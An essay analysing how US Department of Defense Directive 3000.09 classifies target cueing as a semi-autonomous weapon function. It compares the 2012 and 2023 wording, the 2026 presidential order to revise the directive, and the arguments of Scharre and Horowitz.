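# Target cueing as a semi-autonomous function under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

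## How the directive classifies target cueing

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US military's policy on how much of an attack a machine may carry out. It is an internal order, not a statute or treaty, and it binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department when they design, buy, test, field or use weapons with automatic functions. It does not ban autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons into classes, and senior officials review some classes more closely than others. A weapon's class depends mostly on whether the machine or its operator selects the targets.

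Target cueing lies close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A machine cues a target when it draws an operator's attention to an object it has detected as a possible target, for instance by putting a box around a vehicle on a video screen. Under both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, a weapon that cues is still semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Critics argue that an operator who approves a machine's proposal has not selected anything. How well the directive supports either side depends on its exact wording, which the department changed in 2023. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to revisit that wording.

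### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of force against a target, and most of the work comes before any force is used. Suppose a crew on the ground flies an armed drone over a road where they expect enemy tanks. The drone's camera searches the road. Software on board detects something when a patch of the image stands out from its surroundings, which shows only that an object is there. The software then identifies the object by comparing its shape and heat with the patterns of known vehicles. It gives the object a label, perhaps "tank", usually with a score for how closely it matches. It also tracks the object, keeping the label on the same vehicle between video frames as it moves and passes behind trees.

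The software then cues the operator by drawing a box around the vehicle on the screen, sounding a tone in a headset, or adding a line to a list. If it has found six vehicles and the drone carries two missiles, it may also prioritize the vehicles, ranking them by threat, value or ease of attack. The operator studies the picture and decides to attack one of them. The machine may choose the moment to fire, when range and angle are best. In the last seconds, the missile's own seeker steers it onto the target, a step known as terminal guidance.

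Counted this way an engagement has nine steps: search, detect, identify, track, cue, prioritize, decide, fire and guide. A machine can do nearly all of them and the weapon will still be semi-autonomous under the directive, because the operator does the deciding. (Prioritizing is a harder case than it looks, for a reason that lies in the wording.)

A cue shows the machine's results to a person. It damages nothing by itself, and the operator is free to ignore it. But before a box appears around a vehicle, the software has already picked that vehicle out of everything on the road and labeled it. Vehicles the software missed get no box, so the operator starts from the software's short list.

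Engagements do not always run in this order. An operator can spot the tank unaided and point the sensor at it, so that the machine only has to track it. The machine has then cued nothing, because the person did the searching and identifying. A machine can also go straight from identifying a target to attacking it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, from October 2026, describes a *New York Times* investigation of a July 6 attack in which a Russian drone hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and three civilians died. Operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and its software then seems to have chosen what to hit, which investigators believe was a group of propane tanks. On that account, no operator received a cue, because no person had a further decision to make.

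People in defence also use the word "cue" when one machine alerts another. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for software that would let an Army surveillance drone cue a Navy loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air over an area before it strikes. Directive 3000.09 lists only cues that go to operators. A machine-to-machine cue differs because it puts no person between detection and attack unless the designers add one.

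### Three classes of weapon

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines three classes of weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

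The three classes can be distinguished by what happens if the machine finds a target and the operator then does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack. An operator-supervised weapon does, because the operator only had the chance to stop it. Other autonomous weapons also attack, and there may be nobody in a position to object. The definitions give no support for treating operator-supervised weapons as a midpoint between the other two classes. The sensors, software and screen could be identical in all three. For example, when a ship is under fire from many missiles at once, one of the situations for which the department makes special provision for operator-supervised weapons, a box around an incoming missile on the screen is a cue if the gun waits for the operator's approval and a notification if it does not.

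The directive's two main definitions use different tests, which matters for cueing. The glossary defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without an operator, and as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. A weapon might well meet both definitions. For example, a drone's software could be able to find and attack tanks alone, but its makers may have added a step at which an operator must approve each attack. If "can" refers to the whole system, including the approval step, the drone is semi-autonomous. If it refers to what the software could do with that step switched off, the drone is autonomous. The natural reading is that "can" refers to the system as built and fielded, and the rest of the directive fits that reading. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need approval from top Pentagon officials, like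 other autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The department thus classifies weapons by their modes and intended use, and gives little weight to latent ability.

These classes are based on US definitions, which the directive sets out, but international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross defines them much as the United States does, by whether a weapon can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention after activation. Outlook India reports that states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for a definition, ahead of a review conference in Geneva in November. The popular phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out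 of the loop" are not agreed legal categories either, and the department uses none of them in its definitions.

The directive's classes cover only weapon systems, and in 2023 the department expressly excluded autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive therefore covers cueing software built into a drone or a tank, but it may not cover software that runs on a headquarters computer and sends its finds to people who then pass orders to separate weapons. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary. CSIS illustrates the stakes with the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made a formal program of record in March 2026. Bondar and Mande argue that the department still reads its category as one of munitions and drones, and that the directive should cover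 the software that selects targets and directs the force. Strictly, then, cueing is a semi-autonomous *function* only when it happens inside a weapon, and the directive may not classify it elsewhere.

### The definition in 2012 and 2023

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21, 2012. The directive would expire on November 21, 2022, unless the department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The department amended it on May 8, 2017, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement on January 25, 2023, about nine weeks after the expiry date. The department said it updated the directive because of changes in the department and the world over the past decade, and because of its own rules on reissuing directives within set periods. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*,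 Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, called the replacement the first major update since 2012.

The two texts treat cueing in nearly the same way. The table lists the parts of the semi-autonomous definition, followed by the related terms from the glossary and the policy section.

| Part | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Core rule | Weapon "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups "selected by a human operator" | Same rule, "selected by an operator" |
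| Opening of the list | "Semi-autonomous weapon systems that employ autonomy for engagement-related functions" | "Weapon systems that employ autonomy for engagement-related functions" |
| Openness of the list | "including, but not limited to" | "including, but not limited to" |
| Finding the target | "acquiring, tracking, and identifying potential targets" | Same |
| Cueing | "cueing potential targets to human operators" | "cuing potential targets to operators" |
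| Ranking | "prioritizing selected targets" | Same |
| Firing and guidance | "timing of when to fire"; terminal guidance onto "selected targets" | Same |
| Proviso | "human control is retained over the decision to select" | "operator control is retained over the decision to select" |
| Homing munitions | Procedures must "maximize the probability" that the seeker meets only targets a human operator selected | Same, with "operator" |
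| Target selection | Determination that "an individual target or a specific group of targets is to be engaged" | "The identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", with examples |
| Lost communications | Express design rule for unmanned platforms | No such rule |

The core rule determines whether a weapon is semi-autonomous, and the text after it describes weapons that meet the rule. The rule depends on what a weapon is intended to do, not how well it performs, so a semi-autonomous missile that hits the wrong truck has malfunctioned but is still semi-autonomous. Under the rule, an operator may select either a single target or a group, so one decision can authorize several attacks.

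The directive then lists the functions that a machine may perform. Of the nine engagement steps above, the list covers search and detection (under "acquiring"), identification, tracking, cueing, a form of ranking, firing and guidance, and omits only the decision. It names cueing as an ordinary function alongside tracking and guidance, without any special condition. Neither version of the directive defines cueing, and neither glossary specifies how much a cue may contain. As far as the text goes, a bare tone meaning "something is there" and a message that recommends an attack with a weapon already assigned are both cues.

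The words "including, but not limited to" make the list open, so a semi-autonomous weapon can have automated functions that the list does not name. The department therefore does not have to rewrite the directive whenever engineers automate another task. Classification depends almost entirely on the proviso at the end of the list, under which a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups for engagement.

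The proviso's phrase "control … over the decision" seems to require the operator to select the target, so the power to veto a machine's choice is not enough. The core rule refers to targets that an operator has selected, and the glossary has a separate class for weapons that an operator can only override. If a veto were enough, the proviso would admit weapons that attack unless someone stops them. Whether pressing "yes" to a machine's proposal counts as selection depends on the meaning of that word, which the definition does not settle.

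In 2012 the list began "Semi-autonomous weapon systems that employ autonomy for …", so it described weapons already in the class and could hardly serve as a test for putting them there. In 2023 the department dropped the adjective. Any weapon system that uses autonomy for the listed functions is now semi-autonomous, provided that the operator keeps control of selection, so the list and its proviso have become something like a sufficient condition. This gives designers of cueing systems clearer text to cite than the 2012 version did.

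The homing-munition clause deals with a problem that cueing does not raise, but it shows how loosely the department is prepared to read "selected by an operator". Some missiles lock onto their target before launch. Others, known as lock-on-after-launch munitions, fly to an area before the seeker switches on and searches for a target. The space that the seeker can cover when it switches on is its acquisition basket. What the munition can hit depends on what is in the basket at that moment, which the operator cannot see.

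If an operator selects a warship that can make 30 knots and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the ship could by then be anywhere within five nautical miles of its original position. That circle covers nearly 80 square nautical miles and could also contain a ferry. Under the clause, the munition counts as semi-autonomous if the crew use tactics, techniques and procedures, the drilled methods for using a weapon, to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the basket. The clause requires no particular probability. So in this one case the department accepts that an operator has selected a target even though a machine finally picks it out, without being able to check with the operator.

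With target cueing, the machine finds a target before the person decides, which reverses the order for a homing missile. Anyone who accepts the homing clause may find cueing easier to accept, because the operator sees the actual object before the attack. Cueing can also look harder to accept, because the operator had no target in mind until the machine supplied one, whereas the crew that fired at the warship had chosen it before launch.

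### Potential targets and selected targets

Under the list, a machine may acquire, track, identify and cue "potential" targets, but ranking and terminal guidance apply to "selected" ones. If the drafters chose these words with care, the machine may rank targets only after the operator has selected them. For example, an operator who has selected a column of eight tanks may let the weapon determine which to hit first. The list does not mention a machine ranking candidates that no operator has looked at and putting the best ones at the top of the screen, but the ranking in the engagement described earlier was of this kind.

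The textual case for excluding such ranking from the list is fairly strong. The drafters wrote "potential" two items earlier and could have written it again. They also kept the contrast in the 2023 revision, though they changed the wording around it. A plausible reason for the exclusion is that the order of a list of candidates largely determines which of them a busy operator will consider. If the software ranks 40 vehicles and the operator has time to examine three, the other 37 drop out without any person deciding to exclude them.

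However, the directive's list of functions is expressly not exhaustive, so a weapon does not lose its semi-autonomous classification because one of its functions is missing from it. Ranking candidate targets resembles the functions that the list names. Identification already involves some sorting, since software that cues tanks and ignores tractors has in effect ranked the tractors last. The definition of "specific target group" also blurs the contrast between potential and selected targets. It describes a group that an operator may select as "a discrete group of potential targets", so in the 2023 text an object can apparently be a potential target and also belong to a selected group. This suggests that the argument for exclusion relies on a stricter meaning of "potential" than the directive's.

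A weapon that ranks unselected candidates can probably be semi-autonomous, but it probably has to satisfy the proviso directly rather than rely on the words "prioritizing selected targets." The department would then need to ask whether the operator still controls the decision to select when the machine has set the order, and the answer could vary from one weapon to the next. A display that numbers all six vehicles on the road leaves the operator a real choice among them. One that shows only the top candidate, and brings up the next after a yes or a no, merges ranking with cueing, so the operator chooses only whether to attack the object shown. The directive has no separate terms for these two displays, both of which prioritize candidates.

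### What the department changed in 2023

The change that could affect cueing most is in the definition of target selection. The 2012 directive defined selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". Software that labels a shape "tank" does not make that determination. In a cued engagement under that wording, the machine identified the object, and the operator selected it by deciding that the weapon would engage it.

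Since 2023 the directive has defined selection as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". The same glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon use autonomy for "identifying potential targets", so the difference between this permitted function and the human act of selection now depends on the words "for engagement". If they mean "as the target that the weapon will now attack", little has changed, and the operator still selects the target by approving it. They cannot mean "with a view to attack", because a machine that searches a road for tanks on behalf of an armed drone would then select a target every time it cued one, and the glossary lists cueing as something a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Still, the 2023 wording gives critics of cueing a textual argument that they did not have in 2012.

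The directive does not give a reason for the change. One possible reason is unrelated to cueing. "Determination" suggests a conscious decision, so a manufacturer could have claimed that its weapon only matches patterns and therefore never selects a target. "Identification" rules out that argument, because software plainly identifies things. Read that way, the new word makes it easier to call a weapon autonomous when it finds and attacks targets alone. A similar edit in the section on scope replaced the 2012 phrase for munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets" with munitions "capable of automated target selection".

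The removal of the word "human" from the definitions matters less than it appears to. "Human operator" became "operator", "human control" became "operator control", and human-supervised weapons became operator-supervised ones, but the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a computer cannot be one. The 2012 definition was also limited to persons but mentioned only a weapon system. The range of people who count as operators has, if anything, grown, since the pilot of a drone is now an operator even if a colleague handles the missile. The directive's best-known phrase, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", still includes the word "human". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article from the department's own news service, likewise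 stressed continuity, reporting that people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must still act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group", although its core rule depended on the term. An operator might then have claimed to select a group by ordering an attack on all tanks of a certain model in a valley. The 2023 glossary tightened the rule by requiring a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", a flight of aircraft or a flotilla of vessels. It expressly excludes a general class of targets and a specific type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". A weapon that attacks whatever matches a model number, with no later decision by an operator, therefore cannot now be classed as semi-autonomous on the ground that its operator chose the model. Cueing is unaffected as long as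 the weapon refers each find back to the operator. An operator may still tell the software to look for one model of tank, because that instruction governs the search, and selection happens only when the operator settles on particular vehicles.

The 2023 text also has no equivalent to a 2012 requirement for semi-autonomous systems on unmanned platforms, meaning drones and other vehicles with no operator aboard. The systems had to be designed so that, if communications failed or weakened, they would not select and engage any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. This was the only passage on what a cueing weapon should do when its cue cannot reach anyone.

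Other provisions preserve part of the old rule. A drone designed to start choosing targets once its link was lost would have an autonomous mode, so it would no longer count as purely semi-autonomous and would ordinarily need senior review. The 2023 directive also requires a system to break off an engagement or get further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement in line with the commander's and operator's intentions. The 2012 version of this requirement referred only to a timeframe, and the 2023 version adds geographic area and other limits. But the directive no longer explicitly requires engineers to design for a lost link, and its core definition depends on what the department intends a weapon to do, not on what happens when something goes wrong. The 2012 requirement was worth having because jamming is the obvious way to cut off the operator, whose response a target-cueing weapon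 needs for every cue.

Both versions of the directive require interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. In 2023 the department added that an interface might achieve this by showing clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. On a cueing display, this would let the operator tell whether a box around a vehicle marks a target that needs the operator's decision, as in a semi-autonomous weapon, or a target the system is already attacking, as in an operator-supervised weapon. The directive introduces this example with "such as by", so designers may meet the requirement in other ways.

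### The 2026 order and the text in force

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and have it reviewed every year. The stated aims are to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", to ensure deliberate adoption of systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and to stay consistent with the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the military's use of AI. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), repeats the instruction but gives no further detail about the new directive's content.

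The memorandum also gives no direction on cueing, target selection or the classes of weapon. It requires a classified annex, also within 90 days. Its glossary defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it where necessary. If officials applied that definition to Directive 3000.09, they would be using the language of supervision. An operator monitors and corrects an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but must first select the targets for a semi-autonomous one. Nothing shows that the department plans to merge the two categories, but the definition would provide wording for doing so.

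NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report in June 2026 on the military's revised targeting doctrine, which officials approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine is separate from the directive, and its chapter on the future does not change the directive's definitions. But if the AI in such a system initiated attacks, the system would be operator-supervised and autonomous under the 2023 text, and its alerts to the person monitoring it would not be cues in the directive's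 sense.

The order also came during a dispute over the same boundary. The Associated Press's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had insisted the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Directive 3000.09 does not use the term "fully autonomous", but if such a contract adopted the directive's categories, the ban would not cover target cueing, because a weapon that cues targets and waits for an operator's decision is semi-autonomous.

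CSIS welcomes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, overlooking the five-year deadline in the 2012 text. Bondar and Mande want the update to redefine an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. This would bring command software within the directive but would not by itself reclassify cueing, because it keeps "select and engage" as the test without redefining "select". Tan (2026) also favours updating the definitions, rather than overhauling them, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and policy site Just Security on July 24. He starts from the complaint that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

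The ninety-day period that began on June 5 ended on September 3, 2026. On August 13, three weeks before that deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still dated 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, and recorded no change to it, so the entry cannot show whether the department met the deadline. No reissued text is publicly known as of early October 2026, so there is no third wording on cueing to compare with the 2012 and 2023 versions. A reissued version could still exist, because the list includes several directives that only holders of a department certificate can open, and the department could restrict this one in the same way, though both earlier versions were public. Anyone who needs the rule in force should check the date of 3000.09 on the current list before relying on the 2023 wording.

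## The case for classing cueing as semi-autonomous

The fullest defence of the directive's treatment of cueing comes from Scharre, who led the group behind the 2012 text, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015), written between the two versions for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out most of the reasoning. Scharre and Horowitz are well placed to explain what the drafters meant, but they also have a stake in the rule's reputation. Their paper is not about cueing, which it lists with tracking and identifying as an ordinary thing that militaries already do, so the case for classing cueing as semi-autonomous has to come from what they write about radars, homing missiles and the word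 "select".

### Selecting as deciding

Scharre and Horowitz argue that "autonomous" means very little without naming the task that the machine does alone. A landmine and a toaster both use very simple switches and work without a person once somebody has set them, but their risks are very different. The useful question about a weapon is therefore which tasks the machine performs and which a person keeps. Scharre and Horowitz's list of the tasks in an engagement separates "selecting specific targets for engagement" from acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing potential targets. A machine that cues does those four tasks and leaves the selection to a person.

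Scharre and Horowitz then propose definitions intended to be sharper than the directive's. An autonomous weapon system is one meant to select and attack targets by itself after activation, "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". A semi-autonomous weapon uses autonomy in one or more targeting functions, but is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups "that a human has decided are to be engaged". Unlike the directive's definitions, both classify a weapon by the same criterion, whether a person decided on the target. They deliberately use "decide" only for humans, because describing the weapon as deciding would bring in "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will".

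In the example of the armed drone over the road, the software finds six vehicles and draws a box around each, the operator approves an attack on one, and the missile goes to that one. The drone is semi-autonomous because a human has decided to engage that specific target. The cue informed the decision, but the definitions apply regardless of where a decision-maker's information comes from.

The definitions also do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity as independent of its relationship to the person who controls it, so a weapon may get much better sensors, or learn to recognise targets automatically, and remain semi-autonomous for as long as a person chooses the targets. Gregory Allen makes the same point about the official text in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022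 CSIS commentary. He writes that the policy's threshold relates "specifically and exclusively" to the ability to select and engage targets. The definitions do not mention machine learning. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that loiters for up to nine hours, compares radar emissions with a library of enemy radars and dives on a match. It is decades old, and its maker openly calls it autonomous. A new drone with a far better recognition system that stops and waits for an operator is semi-autonomous.

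This argument bears most directly on the classification, but it is partly a stipulation about what "selecting" means. Someone who thinks selecting is mostly a matter of picking one vehicle out of forty will not change their mind on hearing that the word refers to the last step. Scharre and Horowitz's best reply is probably that the last step is the one with consequences, because the operator can refuse every box on the screen, in which case no one is attacked.

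Defenders of the classification could also cite Human Rights Watch, even though it was already campaigning against "killer robots" in 2012. Scharre and Horowitz count it among the organisations whose definitions essentially match their own. Its category of human-in-the-loop weapons covers robots that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". This could mean that the human command covers selecting targets as well as delivering force, which is the directive's position, or that the robot selects the targets and the human only permits the attack. Even on the second reading, Human Rights Watch puts the weapon in the category with the most human involvement, so either way a drone that waits for an operator's approval is classed roughly as it is under the directive. But the second reading has the robot selecting targets, which the defenders want to reserve for the person,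 so it supports their classification while undercutting their reason for it.

### The pilot and the radar track

Radars have cued operators for decades and are the closest precedent that the defenders have. Scharre and Horowitz describe an air-to-air engagement beyond visual range, where the enemy aircraft is too far away for the pilot to see. A computer identifies potential targets, typically from radar data, and conveys them to the pilot. The pilot cannot confirm an aircraft's identity by eye and has no picture of it. The pilot uses the computer's report, the aircraft's altitude and speed, whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" query, and some understanding of the wider situation to judge whether it is appropriate to attack the aircraft or group of aircraft, and then launches a weapon.

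Few people would say that the pilot's radar selected the target. Yet for both the pilot and the drone operator, the machine finds something first and then the person decides. The drone operator has one advantage, which is being able to look at the vehicle inside the box. If the pilot selects the target, it seems odd to deny that the drone operator does too.

The analogy is weaker than it first appears because the pilot can check the radar reading against altitude, speed and the friend-or-foe reply. An operator with a box, a label and a grainy picture may have only the picture to check the label against, and no check at all if the picture is poor. The surroundings also differ. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well where the battlefield is "cleaner", and he finds enemy ships and planes much easier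 cases than individual people. He is writing about weapons that attack alone, but the same presumably applies to cues. A fast object at altitude that does not answer a friend-or-foe signal could be relatively few things, while a hot rectangular object on a road could be many. The radar precedent therefore best supports classing cueing as semi-autonomous where the operator has other information besides the cue.

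The defenders have written down what they think a good decision requires. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) studied statements by advocates of meaningful human control and the weapons then in use. They concluded that such control has three components: operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and designers and trainers have ensured that the weapon works as it should and the operator knows how to use it.

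The pilot could pass that test without ever seeing the enemy aircraft, but an operator who taps "yes" to a box without looking would fail it. The definitions in their other 2015 paper require only that a human has decided, not that the decision meets this standard. Nor did the standard become official US policy, at least under the name "meaningful human control". Horowitz writes that the department has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. The defenders therefore use a demanding notion of a decision to judge whether people control a weapon and a much weaker one to classify weapons, and it is under the weaker one that cueing counts as semi-autonomous.

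### The argument from the existing arsenal

The German navy's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz treat it as the first guided munition and the ancestor of a large family of weapons, including anti-ship missiles, air-to-air missiles and weapons that home in on radars. All of these find or follow a target for the person who fired them. Scharre and Horowitz argue that if this counted as selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They start from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, generally do not exist yet, so a definition that includes large parts of the present arsenal is "almost certainly wrong".

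This argument chooses between definitions by their results, and it has some force. People who worry about autonomous weapons are not usually thinking of the torpedoes of 1943, so a definition that does not separate those torpedoes from the weapons that concern them does not help them either.

The premise has become less convincing, however. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz already had to make an exception for defensive systems in at least 30 countries that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves under human supervision, and further exceptions for the Harpy and the PMK-2, a Russian-made sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from early 2026, Horowitz instead says that the US military and "basically 40 militaries" have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, referring to much the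 same defensive guns and missiles. If such weapons have been around for 40 years, a definition should not be rejected just because it covers some old weapons.

The importance of the argument also depends on the consequences of the label. In a treaty banning autonomous weapons, a definition that included homing missiles would outlaw much of every modern air force's arsenal, and the 2015 paper came out while states and campaigners were discussing such a ban. The directive does not ban any weapons. It already classes some familiar ones as autonomous, such as the Phalanx gun on US warships in automatic mode, and exempts them from senior review. The department could in principle widen the class and write more exemptions. That would be a nuisance, and perhaps a pointless one, but it is a weaker objection than losing much of the arsenal.

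### What a seeker settles

One example of the old weapons in this claim is the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), which attacks enemy radars by homing in on them. Horowitz describes this kind of attack in the Schneider interview, although he calls the weapon "radar-guided". A pilot believes that there is an enemy radar somewhere and that it is a legitimate target, and presses the launch button. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch. Horowitz adds that the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital.

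The pilot chose the target here, in the sense that matters to the directive, by judging it right to attack one radar believed to be in one place. The seeker only had to pick out a signal of the right type from those reaching it and give the missile a direction. It did not assess whether anyone should attack a radar there, that day, next to that school.

If only one radar is transmitting, the seeker's result will match the pilot's choice. But if there are two radars of the same model a few kilometres apart, and the crew of the first switches it off while the missile is in the air, the seeker may pick up the second and the missile may destroy a radar that no person chose. That radar would be hit because of the seeker's matching, not the pilot's decision. Under the directive's definitions, the HARM would still be semi-autonomous, because the pilot intended it for the first radar and procedures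 were supposed to make hitting another one unlikely.

So a seeker can sometimes determine which object gets hit. Scharre and Horowitz do not quite deny this, but they argue that a homing missile has too little time and space to determine much. With a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, a HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy, with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, can fly for at least 2.7 hours, which is 36 times as long. Fired without a specific target, a HARM would most likely find nothing and run out of fuel, so its user has to know of a specific radar beforehand, whereas the Harpy's user only needs to know that some radar may appear.

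They concede that the sensor and algorithm in a loitering weapon may be no more sophisticated than those in a guided missile, and that a missile which locks on after launch may also recognise only a class of targets. The two differ in how people can use them, so the person's choice of target depends partly on physical limits, which could loosen as missiles gain range and endurance.

The HARM example gives limited support for classing cueing as semi-autonomous. The pilot who fires it, like the crew that fired at the warship, has a target in mind before the weapon begins searching, whereas a drone operator who responds to a cue does not. Firing beyond visual range is a closer comparison, because the computer brings the target aircraft to the pilot's attention, and defenders of the classification still argue, plausibly, that the pilot chose it.

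### A line that officials can apply

Scharre and Horowitz want a technically rigorous line because planners use it to direct research and development, and activists need it to identify which projects deserve more scrutiny. A test based on the decision to engage suits this purpose fairly well, because an official can check whether a cueing weapon's design requires an operator to approve the particular target and whether any mode omits that step.

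The alternatives are harder to apply. A test based on how advanced the software is would be difficult to use because "automatic", "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" have no clear boundaries between them, and people describe the same machine differently. By 2015 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had already abandoned ranking systems by "levels" of autonomy. A test based on how carefully the operator thinks would be closer to what people care about, but nobody can apply it to a weapon that is still being designed.

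Allen gives evidence that people in the department misread the policy even so. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen writes. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people. Allen finds it remarkable that an officer developing defences against drones thought the policy forbade functions that it allows and exempts from senior review.

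Both officers were wrong about what the department demands of autonomous weapons, but as far as one can tell, neither was confused about which weapons are autonomous. Their mistakes therefore do not really show that the directive's categories are muddled, though they are sometimes taken that way. The mistake matters for cueing because an officer who believes that policy requires a human approval step may add one to every design and think of it as compliance. On Allen's reading, the step is optional, and choosing to include it makes the weapon semi-autonomous.

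Scharre's notes on the 2023 text offer better evidence that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is itself unclear. He writes that the term "specific target groups" had caused "considerable confusion", and he considers its new definition the most significant clarification in the directive because it bears on what an autonomous weapon is. The department also set up a working group to advise, among other things, on whether a given weapon needs senior approval, which would be unnecessary if the line were obvious. Still, a weapon that cues one vehicle at a time and waits for an answer on each avoids the problem of groups.

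The defenders do not think the 2023 revision moved the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Scharre notes that the substance of the semi-autonomous definition has not changed. An unnamed official told Garamone that the update was "a clarification, not a major change", and Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, briefing reporters that January, spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". If they are right, replacing "determination" with "identification" in the definition of target selection was not meant to turn a machine that identifies tanks into one that selects them. Scharre, who says he comments only on the most significant changes, does not mention that wording in his notes. This is decent evidence of what the revisers intended, though a later official could still read the words as they stand.

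### The argument from usefulness

Pentagon officials mostly defend targeting software by its results. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that a network of AI agents then under construction would get better information to commanders sooner and still keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. Cueing fits that description because an operator who does not have to search forty vehicles by eye may find the right one sooner and have more time to look at it.

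Scharre and Horowitz argue more broadly that precision-guided weapons and radars that identify targets automatically have given people "greater, not lesser, control" over force, because armies can now aim at one building, or one floor of it, where they once bombed whole cities. Most of that gain comes from guidance, which works after the decision to strike, and only some from cueing.

These benefits, even if real, don't determine how to classify a weapon. The Phalanx in automatic mode is useful too, and it is autonomous. Horowitz himself argues for autonomous weapons on the basis of results, telling Schneider that if a machine hits a specific target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old soldier, it "seems like a better weapon system".

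The same is true of Horowitz's favourite theme, human responsibility. In his 2025 article he proposes that, instead of describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop, we speak of the human judgment that authorizes force before anyone deploys a weapon. He imagines an air-to-air missile that has a computer-vision seeker and cannot be recalled after launch. Comparing it with today's AIM-120 missile, he writes that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter". Whether the imagined missile is semi-autonomous depends on whether the pilot fired it at a particular aircraft. Horowitz does not say whether the pilot did, because an accountable person authorized the force either way. His argument is a reason to think that autonomous weapons can be lawful and that somebody will answer for them, but it cannot show that cueing is semi-autonomous.

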